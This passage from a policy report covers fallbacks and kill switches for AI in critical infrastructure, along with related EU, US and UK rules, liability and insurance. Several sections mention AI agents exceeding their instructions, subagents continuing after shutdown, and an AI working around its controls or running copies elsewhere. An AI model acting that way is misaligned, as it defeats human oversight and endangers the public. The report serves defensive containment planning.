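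Staff then cut off the agent's access. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises institutions to list all of an AI system's roles, keys, accounts and tokens before anything goes wrong. Cancelling a key may not be enough, because some systems accept a temporary token until it expires. An agent with a one-hour token could keep working for up to an hour, so staff should also set the pump gateway and the purchasing system to refuse its requests immediately.

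Queued actions can go ahead without the agent. If it has scheduled 12 chemical orders for midnight, the purchasing system will send them unless someone puts them on hold. Staff should revoke the agent's access before they hold the orders, or the agent may add more while they work. Someone has to call the supplier about any orders that have already gone out.

Staff shutting down an AI agent can easily overlook its copies and subagents. Many institutions run important software under a supervising program that restarts it after a crash. This program may treat a deliberate stop as a crash and start a new copy within seconds, so staff have to disable the restart first. Subagents with their own keys can continue after the main agent has stopped, so staff have to trace each one in the logs and revoke its access too. They should save the logs, the agent's instructions and its stored notes before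 deleting anything.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. The practices include building ways to block, contain or end an agent's activity quickly. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to institutions that use such agents.

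### The operator's switch and the provider's

The steps at the water utility let the operator cut the AI off from the institution's own systems, even if the company that provides the model doesn't respond.

The provider can also cut off access, either by suspending one customer's account or by withdrawing a model from all its customers at once. Withdrawal is the only quick way to stop a dangerous model that thousands of institutions rent, but it would also create a common-cause failure, because all of them would need their fallbacks on the same day. Neither action cancels chemical orders already waiting in a utility's purchasing system or affects a model whose weights the utility has downloaded.

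An institution should be able to stop its AI without the provider's help, and to keep working if the provider stops it without warning. A contract can require notice and an emergency contact, but a provider facing a serious danger may not be able to give much notice. It is still unsettled who must notify whom. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as needing clarification.

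### Do kill switches come too late?

Some critics doubt that an emergency stop, often called a kill switch, is much use against AI. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) says, "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." A hypothetical example supports part of this view. If an agent makes 10 wrong changes a minute, and staff take 30 minutes to notice and another 5 to stop it, it makes 350 in total. Cutting the time to stop it from 5 minutes to 10 seconds prevents only about 48 of them. Noticing after 5 minutes instead of 30 prevents 250, and limiting the agent to about three changes a minute prevents about as many.

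A switch can still prevent further harm after the first damage is done. At Knight Capital, stopping the system in the tenth minute would have been too late for the first trades but would probably have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. The critics' point is a good reason to spend more on monitoring and limits than on a faster switch. Institutions can also delay actions they can't reverse. If a bank holds an agent's large payments for an hour before sending them, stopping the agent within that hour can also stop the payments.

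Shutting down an AI can also do harm. If a hospital shuts down the AI that assigns its ambulances, it loses the AI's good choices along with the bad ones, which may delay help. Institutions can usually do something milder. They can limit the AI to giving advice, which a dispatcher checks, or take away only the task it is doing badly. When nothing milder is enough, the harm from shutting it down depends mostly on how well the fallback works.

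A more difficult case is an AI that works around its controls. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and argues that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the risks. For an institution, the practical precaution is to put the switch where the AI can't change it, such as on a separate gateway that only people at a particular desk can manage. Unplugging the gateway's network cable is slower, but it doesn't depend on any software the AI might have altered. Neither measure would stop copies of the AI running on someone else's computers.

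### Testing the isolation

Testing one system at a time can give false confidence. Suppose two treatment plants each have a login server, and each can use the other's as a backup. If both plants have switched to the server at plant A without anyone noticing, plant A passes its test, and plant B also passes if the testers leave its link to plant A connected. But if they cut every link at both plants, nobody at plant B can log in. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together because a partial test may miss dependencies.

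A short test can miss slow failures. A clock that loses four seconds a day will be five minutes slow after 75 days, and one widely used login system by default rejects computers whose clocks differ from its own by more than five minutes. This drift could lock staff out during a three-month isolation, but an hour-long test would not reveal it. Testers can look for such problems by setting the clock wrong on a spare machine or letting a stored password expire.

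The test can interrupt the service, so operators might start when demand is low, with someone at each isolation point who can restore the link within minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* reports a British official's advice to also rehearse shutdown and restart, because realistic exercises teach more than talking through a plan.

After disconnecting, staff have to check that the links are gone. Routers keep tables of where to send traffic, and an old entry could let traffic back in through a forgotten path. The Australian Signals Directorate advises examining these tables on both sides of the boundary and setting up alerts for changes. This is easier when all vital machines share an address prefix. If their addresses all begin with 10.1, for example, any route to such an address in an office router is suspicious.

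### Rebuilding and reconnecting

How much work staff must do before reconnecting a system depends on why they isolated it. After a false alarm, they may only need to confirm that nothing has changed. If an intruder got in, they have to assume that any machine the intruder could reach may contain something harmful.

Staff rebuild the affected machines from trusted copies made before the intrusion and stored offline. An older copy is more likely to be clean, but staff then have to restore more of the later work by hand. They should also replace every password and key, and check the restored machines on a separate network before using them. The British Local Government Association warns councils that their normal disaster recovery arrangements may not be available after a cyberattack, so they should not rely on a single recovery method.

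According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's guidance is to restore a minimum working service before returning fully to normal. For example, a water utility would restore pumping and water testing before billing. Colonial's employees drove over 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline, and collected readings by hand while they couldn't see its control system.

Before operators let the restored control system send commands, they should compare its records with the actual equipment. During manual work, a crew may have closed a valve that the system still lists as open, and starting a pump against that closed valve could damage the pump. Someone has to inspect each valve the crews moved and correct its recorded position. Staff can then enter the other paper records in order of urgency. A second person should check the entries where a mistake could cause harm, since an error rate of 1% across 3,000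 entries would put 30 wrong records into the system.

Staff should normally install missed patches first, then restore links one at a time, with remote access last. If trouble begins, they then know which link to cut. Each restored link may also bring a backlog of delayed data. Suppose a plant has stored 90 days of readings and can send them to the office at ten times the normal rate. It would need ten days to catch up, because new readings keep arriving and the backlog shrinks by only nine days' worth each day. Limiting the transfer rate keeps the backlog from overloading the receiving computers, as waiting email traffic did to Microsoft's restarted servers.

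### Returning control to the AI

An AI system that worked well before an isolation may not work well afterward, because demand may have changed, a sensor may have been replaced, or the provider may have updated the model. Records from the isolation can also mislead a model that learns from recent data. A pump scheduler trained on three months of manual operation might learn to copy a tired crew's habits, so engineers should label the records from those months and decide whether to exclude them from training.

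The safest first step in reconnecting an AI is to run it without letting it act. It receives live data and recommends settings while the fallback stays in control, and staff compare its recommendations with the fallback's settings. If the AI makes no serious error in *n* typical cases, staff can be about 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below 3 ÷ *n*. They would need 300 cases without a serious error to support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 to support a rate below 0.1%. Rare conditions may not come up in these cases, so staff should also test the AI on past emergencies and the exact situation that caused the failure.

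An agent needs other checks if it exceeded its instructions or an attacker took it over. Good answers on test cases don't show that it will stay within its permissions. Staff should look for planted instructions in its stored notes, give it new keys and close the gap it used. The October practices also include verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work.

The AI can then regain control gradually, perhaps starting with one pump on the day shift, within narrower limits than before. The people who approve each step should include someone who will have to run the fallback if the AI fails again. How long this takes should depend on what the institution loses in the meantime. At Winneke, taking an extra month would only use some more electricity, but a hospital with a growing queue of unread scans has more reason to hurry.

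## What do laws and regulators require, and who pays?

Spare staff, isolation drills and hand-operated equipment cost money every year, so an institution may go without them unless a law requires them. Most laws in force deal with the loss of computers in general and don't mention AI. The European Union's AI Act covers AI directly, but its rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

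The table also includes three other EU laws: the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, and the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directive. The remaining rows cover American grid standards, British financial rules and a 2025 Montana law.

| Law | Who must comply | What it demands | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of listed AI systems, from December 2027 | A stop control; backup is optional | Mostly the provider itself |
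| DORA | EU financial firms | Continuity plans, spare capacity, exit plans | The firm, at least once a year |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in essential sectors | Security measures, including backups and crisis management | The organisation; authorities can audit |
| CER | Entities that a member state names as critical | A risk assessment and a resilience plan | Authorities can inspect |
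| US grid standard EOP-008 | Operators of the high-voltage grid | A working backup for the control centre | The operator, every year; auditors check |
| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers and some other financial firms | Important services that stay within set limits | The firm; regulators can review |
| UK critical third party rules | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Plans for serious disruption | The supplier; regulators can review |
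| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Users of "critical" AI in critical infrastructure | A risk management policy | Nobody |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a stop control but not a fallback. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article doesn't require the service to continue after the system stops.

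Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers "may" achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so they can choose another method. A provider that does use redundancy might only add a second server running the same model, which wouldn't help if the model is wrong. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the article. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, covers redundancy and backup plans in its guide to robustness, but the guide can't make them mandatory.

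Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the act's Annex III. These include safety components of infrastructure, emergency dispatch and decisions on public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules apply from August 2, 2028. Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private water company could therefore install an AI system in November 2027 and run it for years without the stop button required of later systems.

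Much of the AI in infrastructure will fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the 2026 regulation, AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as improving performance or efficiency, isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, adds that infrastructure AI counts as high-risk only if the organisation using it is a critical entity under the CER directive. The same program could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another.

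The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on the draft, shows where the line falls:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI that adjusts traffic lights | AI that analyses traffic without changing the lights |
| AI used as a water-pressure sensor | AI that predicts gas pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | AI that forecasts grid imbalances |

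The last example is hard to reconcile with the 2026 regulation. The Commission accepts that bad forecasts could affect grid stability, but sees no direct link to harm. But a blackout can endanger health, so a court might well disagree.

A pump scheduler like Winneke's would probably fall outside the high-risk rules because it saves energy and the plant can run without it. The draft treats several other systems the same way. Operators therefore have a reason to keep a separate fallback, since it can help keep the AI outside those rules. But an AI system outside the rules isn't subject to their checks, so the AI Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that the fallback works.

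Technical standards are meant to turn these general duties into something engineers can test. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement delayed those demands without reducing them. The act requires a lot of documentation but has very few requirements for fallbacks.

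### Rules for finance and essential services

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, is more useful here than the AI Act, although it covers information technology in general. Financial firms must have continuity plans for their systems and test those plans at least once a year. All but the smallest must also keep spare computing capacity. Firms must design network connections that they can cut instantly to stop problems from spreading, a requirement similar to CI Fortify's recommendation of isolation points for operational technology.

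A bank that rents an AI model for a critical function almost certainly needs an exit plan under DORA, because the law covers digital services from outside suppliers. The plan has to show how the bank would move the work elsewhere or in-house, and the bank has to test the plan. But DORA doesn't forbid moving from one AI provider to another that makes similar errors.

Britain's rules require a firm to identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each one, which is the most disruption it could allow before customers or markets suffer intolerable harm. Since March 31, 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. They choose how to do so and test themselves, so whether they prepare for the loss of their main AI model depends largely on whether they consider it plausible. After the overlapping outages of September 2026,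 it would be hard to argue that it isn't. Separate rules cover suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but only if the Treasury has designated them.

The two EU directives cover far more sectors and are less specific. NIS2 requires "business continuity, such as backup management and disaster recovery", but doesn't say how long a service must be able to run without its computers. It mostly leaves out small organisations. Under the CER directive, member states had until July 17, 2026, to identify their critical entities. Each entity's main duties begin ten months after it receives notice, so many won't need a resilience plan until 2027. The plan has to cover recovery and alternative supply chains, but it doesn't have to address AI specifically.

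### A second control room for the grid

The companies that run the American high-voltage grid face the clearest requirement for a working fallback. Under the mandatory standard EOP-008, they must plan for the loss of their main control centre and be able to switch to a backup within two hours. The main and backup arrangements must not depend on each other. Every year, each company must test the switch and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours.

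The same approach could work for AI, because the standard specifies a function, a time limit, independence and a test. But the two control centres could be independent of each other and still rent the same AI model, and an outage at the provider would then affect both. A two-hour test also shows little about whether staff could keep going for weeks, the period CI Fortify sets.

American hospitals and water utilities face looser requirements. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients need an emergency plan and must run two exercises a year, but nothing requires them to practise for the loss of an AI system. Water utilities serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, prepare an emergency response plan, and review both every five years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to introduce a stricter cybersecurity rule, but the water industry and Republican-led states defeated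 it, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Urgent Cyber Threat That Few in Washington Understand*. Experts told the publication that the agency had far too few staff to support tens of thousands of utilities.

### What Montana removed from its law

Montana came close to requiring a fallback for AI itself. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) covered critical infrastructure fully or partly controlled by AI. It would have required whoever used the AI to be able to disable its control and return to human control within a reasonable time, to have a fallback mechanism that would keep the facility operating without the AI, and to review and test these arrangements every year.

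Legislators removed all of this from the final text. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The user writes the policy after deploying the AI, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The act doesn't require anyone to test the policy or submit it to the state, and it sets no penalty for not having one.

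The act is also unclear about which systems it covers. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but it never defines that phrase, so setting a pump's speed might not qualify. The codified version, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), still refers to "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001.

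Summaries of Montana's law can mislead readers about whether it requires shutdowns. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) records that the governor signed the bill on April 16, 2025, but its title for the bill still mentions "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". An amendment removed that requirement, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* notes.

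The change could also affect future rules. The act lets Montana's state and local governments restrict lawful computing only where doing so is demonstrably necessary for a compelling public interest. The first draft listed the ability to shut down AI and restore human control as one such interest, and the final version replaced it with having a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a county could still defend a shutdown rule, though less easily.

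### How voluntary guidance can still count

No law requires operators to follow CI Fortify or the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners. But Crowell & Moring, which sells advice on such matters, expects CI Fortify to become a baseline that is hard to ignore after an incident, and to raise expectations in regulatory examinations, insurance disputes and lawsuits.

In a negligence case, an American court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Official guidance can help show that the danger was foreseeable and that a remedy existed. The judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

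*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a fallback costs a water utility $300,000 a year, and each year there is a 5% chance of a long AI failure that would cause $12 million in losses. The expected loss is $600,000 a year, so under the formula the utility should have the fallback. Courts rarely have such neat numbers, and a utility could reply that the guidance was too general for its plant.

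A utility without a fallback may not be able to defend itself by showing that other utilities had none either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its two tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

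Many people who suffer losses still can't recover them. During the 1977 New York blackout, a tenant fell on his building's dark stairs and sued the power company. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court ruled that the company owed him no duty, because its contract to supply power for the stairs was with the landlord. The court wanted to keep the company's liability manageable. Public agencies also often have some legal immunity.

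An insurer can make following guidance a condition of cover. It might ask on its application form whether the institution has tested manual operation in the past year, and the institution can lose its policy if it answers falsely. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of a login safeguard. The customer agreed to give up the policy.

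That works only while insurers are willing to sell coverage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that they are pulling back and proposes four policies to build a market for AI insurance. Insurers have one good reason to worry in common-cause failures. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 utilities, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. If every utility uses the same model and they all fail together, the average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer faces a 1% chance in any year of owing $1 billion.

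Insurers also lack data on past losses from which to estimate these chances. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests doing the same for the most severe AI risks. The prices would depend heavily on the scenarios chosen, but even a rough price would give a utility's managers something to compare with the cost of a fallback.

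### Why institutions buy too little protection

A fallback that is clearly worth its cost overall may not be worth it to the institution that pays. Suppose that $2 million of the $12 million loss in the earlier example falls on the water utility, as repairs and lost revenue. The other $10 million falls on customers, such as restaurants that have to close and a hospital that has to truck in water. The fallback then saves the utility an average of $100,000 a year but costs it $300,000 a year. It saves the utility and its customers a combined average of $600,000 a year, but a utility that considers only its own finances won't buy it.

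A hospital that pays for a better fallback also protects its neighbours. Better fallbacks at the San Diego hospitals attacked in 2021 would have spared nearby hospitals some of the extra patients. Competition makes it harder for an institution to act alone. A bank that keeps 50 extra staff in case its AI fails has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and customers can't easily see the difference until something goes wrong.

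Published figures on the cost of a fallback for AI are hard to find, but the Irish health service's plans give a sense of scale for cybersecurity as a whole. Its planned improvements average about €94 million a year, nearly as much as the €102 million it once reported as the total cost of the 2021 cyberattack. Counting only the health service's own costs, and not harm to patients, the spending would pay for itself only if it prevented such an attack almost every year.

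Small operators also face some costs that hardly shrink with size. An extra operator who can run the plant by hand might cost $90,000 a year. That is 45 cents per household in a city of 200,000 households, but $45 in a town of 2,000 households. Ten such towns could share the operator for $4.50 per household, which would work well if their AI systems failed at different times. But if all ten used the same AI supplier, they might all need the operator on the same day.

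*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that differences in resources strongly affect how operators manage AI risks. It called for more help for poorer operators, including money and staff.

### Three sets of proposals

The main argument of *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on December 3, is about timing. American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The paper warns that the same thing is happening with AI, and that fixing problems later could become prohibitively expensive. It also predicts that AI will gradually replace workers, leaving fewer people who could step in.

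The argument for acting early is strongest for decisions that are hard to reverse. Fitting handwheels while a plant is under construction costs much less than adding them later, and a retired operator's knowledge may be impossible to recover. The argument is weaker for detailed rules about AI software, which could be out of date within a year or two. The comparison with the internet is reasonable, but it is an analogy, and nobody has measured how much early action would save.

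The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on November 17, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. They cover basic cybersecurity, the use of AI to defend operational technology, and resilience during disruptions. The coalition held four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. It concludes that keeping services running should be a central aim of American policy on AI security.

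The coalition is an industry group. Its founders in 2022 included Claroty, Honeywell and Tenable, which sell security products or industrial equipment, so its members stand to gain from more spending in the first two areas. Basic security is still worth having, but a utility with one grant might protect its customers better by training a second operator than by buying AI to watch its network. The Cipher Brief reports that the members also disagree about how regulation should balance public safety against other concerns.

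*Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), by the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, describes a 100-day volunteer project to help "cyber-poor" operators, those with the least money, in services such as water, electricity and medical care. The institute argues that policymakers get most of their advice from security vendors and large companies whose main concern is keeping data confidential, whereas a small waterworks mainly needs to keep water flowing.

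The project suggests that an operator that can't protect a connection should remove it, and might hold a "Day Without Internet" to practise working by hand. It is also considering standard questions for suppliers, model contract terms, and a programme to replace equipment that no longer gets security updates, like "Cash for Clunkers", the American scheme that paid people to trade in old cars. These were plans when the project began in September. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026), the team will present its recommendations on December 9.

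The replacement programme could do some harm, because old equipment is often easier to run by hand. A new controller may get security updates but leave workers with no manual control. Grants could therefore require new equipment to keep working without its network connection.

### Mandates, subsidies, contracts and liability

A mandate most directly addresses the gap between private and public benefit, and it stops careful firms from losing business to careless ones. The best model is probably the grid standard, which requires operators to show every year that the backup works. Montana's law requires only a document and may produce little else. Regulators could adopt PCAST's idea of minimum delivery objectives for essential services and let each operator choose its own fallback. A plant like Winneke could then rely on its local rules, while a hospital might need more staff.

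Critics of mandates rightly point out that a small operator may be unable to comply without help, and that a regulator without enough inspectors may end up only checking paperwork. It therefore makes sense to start with large operators whose failure would affect many others, and to have an outsider watch the test.

Subsidies suit small operators better. In the $300,000 example, a grant of a little over $200,000 a year would make the fallback worthwhile for the utility, and the fallback would still save society more than its full cost. Governments tend to prefer paying once for equipment, but most human fallbacks need money every year for staff and practice. A subsidy can also pay for things an operator would have bought anyway. A regulator that sets a utility's prices could instead let the utility recover the cost from customers, which is fair if they benefit but hard on poorer households.

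Institutions can use contracts to bind AI suppliers that no infrastructure regulator oversees. A hospital's contract can require a stop control that the hospital can operate itself, a licence that works offline and notice before a model changes. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, critical entities can use their purchasing documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules without revealing that they are critical entities. A single small hospital has little power over a large AI company, but a national health service or a group of towns buying together might have enough. These terms mostly apply to new contracts, so they take years to cover every system.

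Liability costs the government little and lets each operator decide what to do. The water utility would have to pay at least 40% of other people's losses for the fallback to be worth buying, since 5% × ($2 million + $4 million) = $300,000. Cases like *Strauss* suggest that courts often require much less than that. A small utility might also go bankrupt before it had paid, and its customers would still need water. Liability is more promising against large suppliers, which can afford the damages and are often the only ones able to fix the model, but their contracts usually cap what they owe.

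Further up the supply chain, ARI wants the US government to treat AI infrastructure as its own critical infrastructure sector. It argues that existing rules don't manage risks across the whole industry and that the sector would benefit from the coordination this status brings. Designation alone wouldn't require AI companies to keep their services running, or hospitals to manage without them. But it could help establish how many institutions depend on the same model, which a state would need to know before paying ten towns to share one operator.
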